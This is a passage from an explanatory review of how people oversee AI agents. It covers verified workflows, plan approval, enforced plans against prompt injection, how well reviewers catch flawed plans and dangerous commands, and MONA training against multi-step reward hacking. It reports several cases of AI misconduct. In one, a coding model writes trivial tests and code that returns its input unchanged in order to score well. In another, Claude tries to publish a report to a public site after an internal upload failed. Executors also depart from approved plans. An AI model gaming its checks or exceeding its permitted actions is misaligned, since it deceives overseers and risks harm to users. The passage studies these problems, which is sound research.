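Fixed control flow also makes a workflow suitable for mathematical proof. Earlier formal tools covered single parts of the problem, such as contracts for individual tool calls. Lean4Agent, which translates workflows into Lean, covers the whole workflow, but its proofs are about a simplified model. Each step becomes a node with a type, an instruction in plain language, and the variables it reads and writes. Arrows show which step may follow which. Lean works with the preconditions and postconditions attached to each node and does not interpret the instruction.

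The proof assumes only that the model can complete a step whose preconditions hold. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time meets this assumption, but it will often fail somewhere in a workflow with many steps. The proof therefore shows that the steps fit together, but not how often the model completes them.

Whether the steps fit together is still worth checking, because the faults are easy to miss. In one workflow for software repair, the step that verified the fix needed evidence from an earlier step. The author had given every step a type that runs without the conversation history, so the evidence never arrived. Another workflow judged the options of a multiple-choice question one after another in a single conversation, so earlier verdicts could influence later ones. Of 40 workflows for answering questions about AI papers, 21 failed the check, 13 of them only because they broke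 conditions on the workflow as a whole, such as which steps may see which information.

Workflows with a valid proof still failed on about two in five of a set of hard software problems and almost two in three questions about AI papers. For each of these two tasks, Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed it. Those that passed solved 58.3% of the software problems, against 43.5% for those that failed, and answered 36.6% of the questions correctly, against 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of these workflows, but the check would apply in the same way to one written by an engineer.

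A workflow that had passed checking failed on a bug in Django, a widely used web framework. GPT-5.2 repaired only the surface symptom, and the verification step accepted the fix although tests were still failing, so the postcondition was false on that run. The system's third check, which examines records of runs, traced the failure to the verification step. A model then rewrote the instruction to require following the whole chain of errors and running the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

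A language model had written the formal conditions, so the researchers checked all 1,460 of them in the 12 tested workflows by hand. They found 36 mistakes, mostly conditions that were too permissive, and correcting them changed none of the verdicts. However, some conditions have no precise definition, and for these Lean checks only that the variables they name exist. A model must judge their meaning from the record of a run.

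*Lean4AgenticRL* extends the method to agents that write a new plan for each problem, but this requires more interpretation. A model has to translate the plan into formal stages and then match each recorded action to a stage. In a fixed workflow, the program already tracks which step it is running.

### Where people use fixed workflows, and where they check them

Fixed workflows were the normal choice in deployed systems in 2025. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed the developers of 86 such systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows, some with more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore without constraint, and that agent worked in a sandbox, with automatic tests before anything reached the live system. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than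 five.

The teams said they gave up some capability for more control. Many also limited the damage a mistake could do, for example by giving the agent read-only access. The participants came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the shares as fixed estimates for the field. The study ended in November 2025, and practice may have changed since.

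Human judgement was the most common form of evaluation, used for 74% of the systems whose developers answered that question. In some teams, experts help build test cases during development. In others, people are the last check in live use. At one company, for example, an agent recommends a response to a technical fault and an engineer carries it out. Some teams have a second model score each answer, and an expert reviews the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, nobody would notice if the scoring model became overconfident.

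Fixed steps make a workflow easier to test, but surprisingly few teams took advantage of this. Three-quarters of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected outputs, and relied on comparing versions in live use and on feedback from users and experts. Building such a set took some teams months. Test results also go out of date when the model changes, because prompts and workflows become tuned to one model's behavior. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one would have broken their workflow.

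Human checks look different in public workflow templates. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 templates for n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting blocks on a screen. They traced the paths from each language model to actions with outside effects, such as sending a message or changing a database.

| Path from the model to an outside action | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Passes through branching, parsing or other program logic | 41.8% |
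| Reaches the action with no such logic and no person | 26.5% |
| No path to an outside action | 22.7% |
| Includes human approval | 2.8% |
| Could not be traced | 6.2% |

Even the 2.8% may be too high, because a template counted if one path had an approval step, even if other paths could bypass it. Only 684 templates, or 11%, had any error handling that the researchers could link to a model's output, and most of it consisted of settings such as "retry" or "continue anyway". These settings respond when a step crashes or returns nothing, but they don't help when the model returns a fluent wrong answer.

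In one template written to demonstrate human oversight, a model improves a submitted text and the program sends it to a reviewer by Slack or email. The program publishes the text if the reviewer approves it, follows a separate branch if the reviewer rejects it, and refers the matter to a manager if the reviewer does not reply in time. The author had to anticipate that a reviewer might not reply. Without a branch for that case, a workflow might wait forever or publish by default.

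The 74% and the 2.8% are compatible because they measure different things. Pan and colleagues asked developers about any human evaluation of deployed systems, whereas Tang and colleagues looked for an approval step inside templates, many of which may be demonstrations that nobody uses for real work. Checks can also happen outside a template. For example, one n8n template sorts incoming email and saves a suggested reply as a draft. It contains no approval step, but a person still has to send the draft.

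## What does approving a model's plan guarantee?

A model that plans for a specific task can allow for things that the author of a fixed workflow could not have foreseen. But approval alone guarantees only that someone accepted the text of the plan before work started. Any stronger guarantee depends on how detailed the plan is, whether later changes also need approval, and whether anything forces the executor to follow it.

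### The approval cycle

In Magentic-UI, Microsoft's 2025 research prototype, an orchestrator leads a team made up of agents and the user. The orchestrator checks whether a request is clear enough, sends the user a question if it isn't, and then writes a plan. For example, Mozannar and colleagues describe a request for a spreadsheet of recent research papers on computer use. In the first step of the plan, a web-browsing agent searches by keyword and gathers the details. In the second, a coding agent puts the titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links into a file.

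Until they accept a plan, users can edit its steps directly, describe a change in a message or ask for a new plan. One reason to involve them is that they often know things the model doesn't. For example, a plan to buy a laptop charger might start at Amazon when the user knows the official one is sold only on the manufacturer's site. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, counts joint planning as one of four kinds of oversight work. Developers need it because agents left entirely alone often fill gaps in their instructions wrongly.

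After the user accepts the plan, the orchestrator decides in each round whether the plan needs replacing, which agent should act next and what instruction to give it. A replacement plan needs the user's approval, but other instructions go straight to an agent. The user can watch and pause the work at any time, but a change returns for approval only if the orchestrator classifies it as a change of plan.

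A separate check, the action guard, determines whether individual actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may require it, so a model judges each click. The guard works independently of the plan, so a user who has approved a plan to order a pizza may still have to approve the payment.

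### How much the user's involvement helped

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file handling and some programming. Running on GPT-4o without a user, it answered 30.3% correctly. They then had a second model simulate the user. The score rose to 42.6% when that model was o4-mini, which is stronger than GPT-4o, and to 51.9% when it was GPT-4o with extra notes about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

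It is hard to say how much of this gain came from approving plans, because the simulated user did more than accept or reject them. It commented on the plan, answered questions during the work and supplied the final answer when the system had none. The user with the notes supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Still, information about the task helped more than a smarter user did, which fits the charger example.

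Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Several said that the system followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not incorporated their changes. Five found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. The plans also had few steps. The median was two on three of the study's four benchmarks, and a user who approves a two-step plan for a long task leaves a great deal undecided.

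### Approval covers only what the plan states

The iron question shows how much a short plan can leave open. Suppose a model offers one of these two plans.

| Choice | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Which studies count? | "Find studies of iron supplements" | Randomised trials of iron tablets in adults, and meta-analyses of such trials |
| Whose results apply? | Not stated | People with low iron stores but no anaemia, like the user |
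| How does quality matter? | "Assess the quality of the trials" | Leave out trials with a high risk of bias, and list them with reasons |
| Which outcomes matter? | "Summarise the findings" | Tiredness after 12 weeks, and side effects |
| What if few trials remain? | Not stated | Stop and ask if there are fewer than three |

A review based entirely on anaemic patients would fit the vague plan, and so would a review that excluded them. The two could easily reach opposite conclusions. If a user approved the plan expecting anaemic patients to be excluded, it would be odd to say they had approved using them, even though the plan's description fits both reviews.

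A plan in effect permits a set of ways to do the task. If it leaves ten independent yes-or-no choices open, it permits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. When a plan is approved and the executor follows it, the run is guaranteed to be one of those 1,024, but it is guaranteed to be acceptable only if all of them are. Similarly, in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instruct a model that monitors coding agents that authorising a goal does not approve every unmentioned choice about how to reach it.

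Something similar happened in the Magentic-UI study. One task was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. The task description did not include where the family lived, and one participant noticed that, when looking up prices, the system had assumed they were not Washington residents.

When nobody states a choice, arbitrary features of the input can settle it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) studied customer-service tasks in which an agent could usefully read either of two records first. On retail tasks without a plan, GPT-5.6 Luna chose a certain record first in 96.7% of runs when that record came first in the customer's list of orders, and in none when the list was reversed. Across three models and two kinds of task, reversing the list changed how often a model chose a given record first by 63 to 98 percentage points. When a plan stated which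 record to read first, the models nearly always complied, whatever the order of the list.

The comparison was with no plan at all, and a vague plan might steer a model slightly more than that. The choice was also harmless, since both records were useful and reading them changed nothing. But an iron review that leaves the choice of studies open could depend in the same way on which papers a search engine lists first. Stating a choice in the plan also does not make it a good one. When Li and colleagues let the agents finish whole tasks, success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, and most of these differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

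More detail therefore makes approval mean more, but a precise plan takes longer to read, and the user has to make decisions before anyone knows what the literature contains. A threshold of three trials may look silly once the search has found two excellent ones. The last row of the table deals with this by specifying when the executor should come back and ask. It is most useful to state the choices that could change the answer and that the executor will be no better placed to make later. Even a precise plan protects users only if they notice what is wrong with it, and people often don't.

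### When software enforces the plan

In Magentic-UI, even a precise plan only guides the executor. Given the instruction "stop and ask if there are fewer than three", the executor could still continue with two, and executors do sometimes deviate from approved plans. Preventing this requires software that runs the plan and allows nothing else.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with a program that a model writes. Its purpose is security. Web pages and documents can contain text that a model mistakes for instructions, so CaMeL fixes the steps before any model has read outside material. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

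1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees what they return.
3. When a step requires reading outside text, the program passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as "yes" or "no".
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before a tool call it can apply a policy, for example that private data may go only to people allowed to read it.

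This gives a guarantee called control-flow integrity. The plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, and it limits which tools can run and in what order. Data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. In the iron review, the contents of a paper could lead the program to discard that paper, but they could not add a step, remove the check for bias or change the order of the work.

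The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the planning model relies on both, and if the interpreter works correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the interpreter can miss indirect dependencies between values, so a policy may treat a value as more trustworthy than it is.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify two further limits in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. CaMeL assumes that each tool does only what its description claims, and it does not protect the models' judgement. For example, a paper's praise for its own methods might lead a model to give it a better rating for risk of bias than it deserves, and the program would then reach a worse answer despite running exactly as written.

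The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent's output may become part of the instructions that the next agent trusts, so outside data can affect the next agent's steps even though each agent meets the condition by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues restored the guarantee by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and by having the interpreter keep anything a tool returned out of the instructions.

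None of this requires a human to write the program, or even to read it. The interpreter confines a bad program as strictly as a good one, and enforces a model's steps as strictly as an engineer's. Who wrote the steps does affect how good they are likely to be.

Approving a plan involves judging that its steps are the right ones, which enforcement cannot do. If nobody has read an enforced program, it may omit the blood test every time. With an approved plan, the executor may still skip the test even if the plan includes it. A system can have both approval and enforcement, for example when a Claude Code user reads a script before a separate program runs it.

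### What enforcement costs

Fixing the steps in advance prevents some tasks from being completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which sensors on a chiller are relevant to compressor overheating. An orchestrator delegated the work to four specialised agents. When every agent used CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

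Most of the failures happened because the planning model settled the plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. An iron review could fail in the same way if a paper had been retracted and replaced by a corrected version. An ordinary agent could fetch the new version, but a program could do so only if it had a branch for retractions.

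*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction that helps explain the drawback of fixing a plan in advance. It calls a task data-independent if the same tool calls, in the same order, and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Completing today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. A fixed program can handle some data-dependent tasks with branches and loops, but only if the planning model wrote it to cover the possibilities that arise.

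The FIDES system lets the model choose each step as it goes, hides some data from it and checks consequential actions against a policy. With the policy checks switched off, hiding the data reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. Fixing the whole plan reduces task completion much more, but FIDES produces no complete plan that anyone could approve in advance.

Rules about where data may flow can reduce task completion further. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes one complete plan for each request, and an interpreter that cannot add, remove or reorder steps runs it. The system completed 53% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Completion fell to 29% when the researchers added checks on data flow. Most of the loss came from plans that used untrusted information in an action requiring trusted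 input. Many legitimate tasks need to do this, such as paying the amount stated on an invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without such policies, so their 21.6-point loss comes from fixing the steps in advance, and a deployment with strict policies would probably lose more.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same benchmark. CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, which lets the model keep choosing its next step. SecureClaw's developers made the comparison themselves, using an adapted version of CaMeL, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

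Stronger models seem to lose less, probably because their programs cover more of what can happen, but this also makes the programs longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run. Users can easily read a two-step plan in Magentic-UI, but few would check 40 branches before an agent changes a browser setting.

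### Reviewing what the plan left open

Another approach is to accept that plans will have gaps and look for the ones that matter while the work is going on. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues added three reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

- An ambiguity review looks for choices that the plan or request leaves open and that could substantially affect the work.
- An adjustment review examines changes to the planned approach and asks whether they need further tests, disclosure or the user's approval.
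- A result review checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

They tried the reviews on five research tasks. In one, the plan mentioned both accuracy and recall but did not specify which to optimise. The review found the gap, Codex asked, and the user chose accuracy. In another, a fallback procedure changed how the experiment assigned random seeds. Codex disclosed the change and restored the original method. In a third, a new method had scored higher than the baseline, but their search budgets were unequal, so Codex reported that the new optimiser might not explain the whole gain. Without the reviews, Codex did not disclose the key problem in any of the five tasks.

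An approval step at the start could have caught only the first of these, since the other two arose during the work. But five chosen cases can't show how often the reviews would miss something. Codex also reviewed its own work, so whatever led it to cause a problem may also lead it to overlook that problem.

To make the reviews easier, a program without any model calls collects evidence from the code or the record of the work. It groups related items, such as an instruction, the action taken and the result, and links each to its source. A model then reads the groups and decides what the user should verify. Sun and colleagues tested this with eight models. In one test, they removed requirements from a software specification and asked each model to find behaviour in the code that the specification no longer determined. This task is similar to reviewing a vague plan. The best model, Kimi K3,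 scored 0.494 with the ordinary files and 0.558 with the grouped evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed requirements and false findings.

Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The model saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision. Grouping the evidence helped seven of the eight models, but the best score was only 0.518 out of 1. With the ungrouped record, three of the models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions on average, but in only 42% of the longest third. The instructions also told the models that every session contained a decision worth raising, whereas a reviewer in ordinary use would first have to work out whether there was any reason to interrupt the user.

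## How well do people judge the plans they approve?

Approving a plan protects a user only if the user can tell a sound plan from a flawed one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test of this. Its analysis covers 248 online participants, who each worked on six everyday tasks, such as changing an alarm or paying a credit card bill. A model wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Only some participants could edit the plans. Some in both groups could correct the model's individual actions as it worked, which made four conditions of about 60 people each.

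The study used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Even when a plan earned top marks, the executor got about a third of the tasks wrong. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often plans fail today, but it is useful evidence about how people react to a plausible plan with a mistake in it.

Three of the six plans contained a fault. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as matching the plan if the answer was yes for a plan that experts gave full marks, or no for any other plan. The ranges below cover the four conditions.

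| Task | Fault in the plan | Trust matched the plan | Success with no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Puts both trades in one step, so the executor makes only one | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Has no step for finding the full card number | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Ends with a step that no available action can carry out | 3–10% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | None | 80–97% | 95% |
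| Book return flights | None | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 75–85% | 6% |

Participants who could not edit the plans all saw identical ones, so their answers are easy to compare. Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of them trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the sound ones, so their answers gave almost no information about which plans had faults. Their high accuracy on sound plans does not show that they could recognise them, because someone who trusted every plan would score 100% on the sound plans and 0% on the flawed ones.

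This result needs qualifying because the score compares trust with an expert's rating, not with the outcome. The credit card plan was rated as flawed but usually worked, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The Japan plan got full marks, but the executor usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust because it could not succeed as written. The tutorial had explained that each main step becomes a single action, but 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan still trusted it.

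All the flawed plans were also for tasks that people in a small pilot had rated as riskier. That should have helped participants, since people who perceived more risk tended to trust plans less.

### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale and raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. It made no clear difference to the credit card plan and made the TV repair plan slightly worse. The three sound plans also fell, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, success fell from 95% with no user involvement to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not correct the actions.

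Overall, the shares of tasks that ended correctly were close.

| | Could not correct actions | Could correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Could not edit plans | 54% | 53% |
| Could edit plans | 47% | 56% |

These overall differences could be due to chance, but people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and correcting actions took more effort. The group that did both had both kinds of extra work and scored two points higher than the group that did neither. Editing also made people less confident in the plans, but no better at telling which ones deserved confidence. One participant left most plans unedited because "they looked fine".

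Correcting the executor's actions helped most on the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6% to 23%. The plan was sound, and the mistake appeared only when the executor picked an itinerary, so editing the plan could not have fixed it.

The damage to sound plans matters more as models improve. Let d be the share of plans that are flawed, as before. Suppose reviewers repair a share a of the flawed plans and spoil a share b of the sound ones. Editing reduces the number of flawed plans only if

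d × a > (1 − d) × b

Editing fixed roughly 12% of currency tasks. If reviewers repair 12% of flawed plans and half of all plans are flawed, as in this experiment, editing helps as long as reviewers spoil fewer than 12% of the sound plans. If 10% of plans are flawed, that limit falls to 1.3%, and if 1% are flawed, it falls to 0.12%. A reviewer who makes small changes to every plan could therefore improve a weak model's results but make a strong model's worse.

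### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of permission requests, in which Claude asks to take a single action such as running a command. People evidently approve plans less automatically than permission requests, but the figures don't show whether they reject the right plans.

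If reviewers reject a share c of flawed plans and a share f of sound ones, the overall rejection rate is

d × c + (1 − d) × f

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers detect flawed plans. Suppose 30% of plans are flawed. A careful reviewer who rejects 90% of the flawed plans and 17% of the sound ones rejects 39% overall, as does a reviewer who rejects 39% of all plans at random. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have just thought of a new requirement. To measure detection, researchers have to know which plans are flawed, as He and colleagues did. In the groups that could not edit, both c and f were about 13%.

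Anthropic did measure how often people catch dangerous permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check that uses a classifier to block destructive or irreversible actions stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

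People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

Adding the testers' refusals to the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers also tended to miss the same commands as the check, refusing 15% of those it caught but only 5% of those it missed.

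There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to plans. The testers judged single commands in the middle of other work, whereas a plan usually arrives before the work starts and describes all of it. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. And Anthropic published the results to justify an upcoming product change that would make the automatic check the default for many users and stop asking them to approve each action.

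The company's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the harm. The company also did not assign users to the modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

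The automatic check also makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked it with synthetic examples, the check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure. That advice is consistent with the tester study if people look harder at rare requests they know are important, but the study did not test this.

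Reviewing a plan can't catch some harmful actions. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A plan to "upload the report" would have looked fine. An automatic check stopped the attempt because it examined the action when Claude proposed it.

### Reading the plan instead of the work

A plan can also mislead people after the work is finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes Microsoft researchers' interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Five of them treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, so a good plan reassured them about the finished code. One said he looks at the plan and doesn't care what the agent does in between.

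Reviewing a plan is appealing because it is much shorter than the code. The developers also found agents' code harder to review than their own, and they had to review it again after each round of corrections. Several put a lot of work into the plan so that they would have less to check later. But this works only if the agent follows the plan, and most of the developers rarely watched closely enough to know whether it did.

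Other developers relied on passing tests or a quick look at the changes. Some trusted the agent when they worked with an unfamiliar programming library because they had no basis for judging it. But one developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked.

The interviews show that experienced users can approve a plan, never check whether the agent followed it, and still regard the work as reviewed. They can't establish how common these habits are, because 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, and they mostly gave agents small tasks.

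*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in an experiment with Magentic-UI. Twelve people judged whether the system's answers were right. Each person saw some answers with a flowchart of the steps, and others with a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% of the time with the list.

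People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". That may well be true, but logical steps can still include a misread price or a search that missed the right page.

The two displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another 12 people. It helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. Showing people better information about the work may therefore save time without making their approval more reliable.

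### Where reviews of finished code broke down

People can test finished work, which they cannot do with a plan. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use that opportunity. Thirty-six people who knew Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person received two correct programs, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. The programs with silent defects passed the built-in checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

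One task was to add up the charges on a member's account. The defective program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. But testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) for which the researchers had a result.

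| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Ran the required checks | 71 |
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed without this kind of targeted check. The largest loss came between the second and third stages. Most people made an effort, but many only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on screen but did not understand what it meant.

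People seldom knew that their review had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they had not.

People can get better at some of this. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain.

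A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result may not be reliable. Detection also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors, but only 8% of the errors in a program that merged class times.

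### The missing experiment

These studies don't show whether people are better at reviewing plans, actions or finished work. Fixing a defect in a program is a harder test than refusing a command, while He and colleagues asked only whether people trusted a plan. The faults also varied too much for anyone to rank the three kinds of review by the percentages.

The studies suggest that people often approve things because they look plausible, and that they do better when they have a specific requirement to check. Checking is harder with a plan, because the reviewer has to imagine how each step will turn out, whereas the people who caught the refund error could run a charge and a refund and look at the total. A plan reviewer can still notice that the plan misunderstands what they want, and plan review may be most useful for catching this. A user who knows about their own blood test can tell, without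 running anything, that an iron plan ignores it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well people judge plans. Its 214 participants received five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants gave less accurate feedback on these three tasks than on the two with sound plans. But each draft followed its plan, including any fault, and participants saw both before giving feedback, so the results can't show what they would have caught from the plan alone.

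Ghosh and colleagues also tried to make people think harder about the plans. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, while others had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed. In the raw results, participants asked about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, those asked about failure gave the least accurate, and those asked neither question fell in between. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, this order reversed, as did the comparison between flawed and sound tasks. This could happen if the adjusted analysis counted wrong answers where the raw one counted right ones, so it is unclear whether the questions helped.

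A better experiment would give people plans from a current model, with no draft or result attached, and plant faults in a small share of them. The share should be small because people who see a fault in every second plan, as they did in He and colleagues' experiment, may be more alert than someone who has just approved 20 good ones. The faults should include false assumptions about the user as well as missing steps, since people may be much better at spotting one than the other. Other participants would review the actions or the finished work for the same tasks, instead of the plans. The researchers could compare how many faults each group caught, how much sound work it rejected or spoiled, how long it took and how good the final results were.

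Giving the same plans to an automatic reviewer would also be useful. Anthropic compared people with an automatic check on dangerous commands, but none of these studies makes that comparison for plans.

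## Can approval of plans replace outcomes in training, and can a model give it?

A user's approval of a plan affects one task, but rewarding a model in training for steps that an overseer approves shapes how it plans every later task. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way of training on approval called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, in which a step's reward never depends on what happens after it. The model still proposes every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but much of the selection among steps is based on judgements made in advance instead of on results.

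### How MONA assigns credit

Suppose a model receives a reward rᵢ at each step i of a task with n steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with that reward and with everything that follows, so it favours actions with a high expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ⁱrₙ

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give distant rewards less weight. MONA credits the action only with

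rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The learning algorithm looks no further than the current step. Any foresight that this training adds has to come from the overseer.

The iron review shows the difference. Suppose the model asks the user a clarifying question and then writes an answer, which the user rates. It could ask what the user's blood test showed, or ask a leading question such as "You mainly want to know that iron is safe, don't you?" The overseer scores the useful question 0.8 and the leading one 0.5. The useful question leaves the model with a hard problem to solve, so the user rates its answer only 0.4. The leading question lets the model give an easy answer, which the user rates 0.9.

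With γ = 1, the useful question totals 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the leading question totals 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so ordinary training reinforces the leading question. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.5, so it reinforces the useful one. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick, because the leading question doesn't look especially useful in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues would call the leading question part of a multi-step reward hack. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that reward but not enough alone. A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response it can react to.

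MONA is easy to add to existing training. Developers record attempts as usual, cut each one into single-step episodes, add the approval scores and run a standard learning algorithm on those episodes.

### What the theorem covers

The main theoretical result is that MONA limits control incentives. An action has a control incentive over something if changing that thing could raise the reward that training credits to the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action has this incentive over every later situation and reward, while under MONA the incentive covers only the action's immediate result, immediate reward and approval.

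The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts. MONA doesn't count later rewards, so no such path runs through a later situation, and the agent has no incentive to control later situations.

Replacing outcomes with approval guarantees that training does not reward strategies spread over several steps, as long as the approval does not depend on later events. The model still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that a useless step will help later.

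### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they assigned credit for them.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for correctness but, by design, not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code then earned reward for passing the tests, with a small penalty for length.

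After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on hidden tests. The MONA model received less measured reward but did better on them. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

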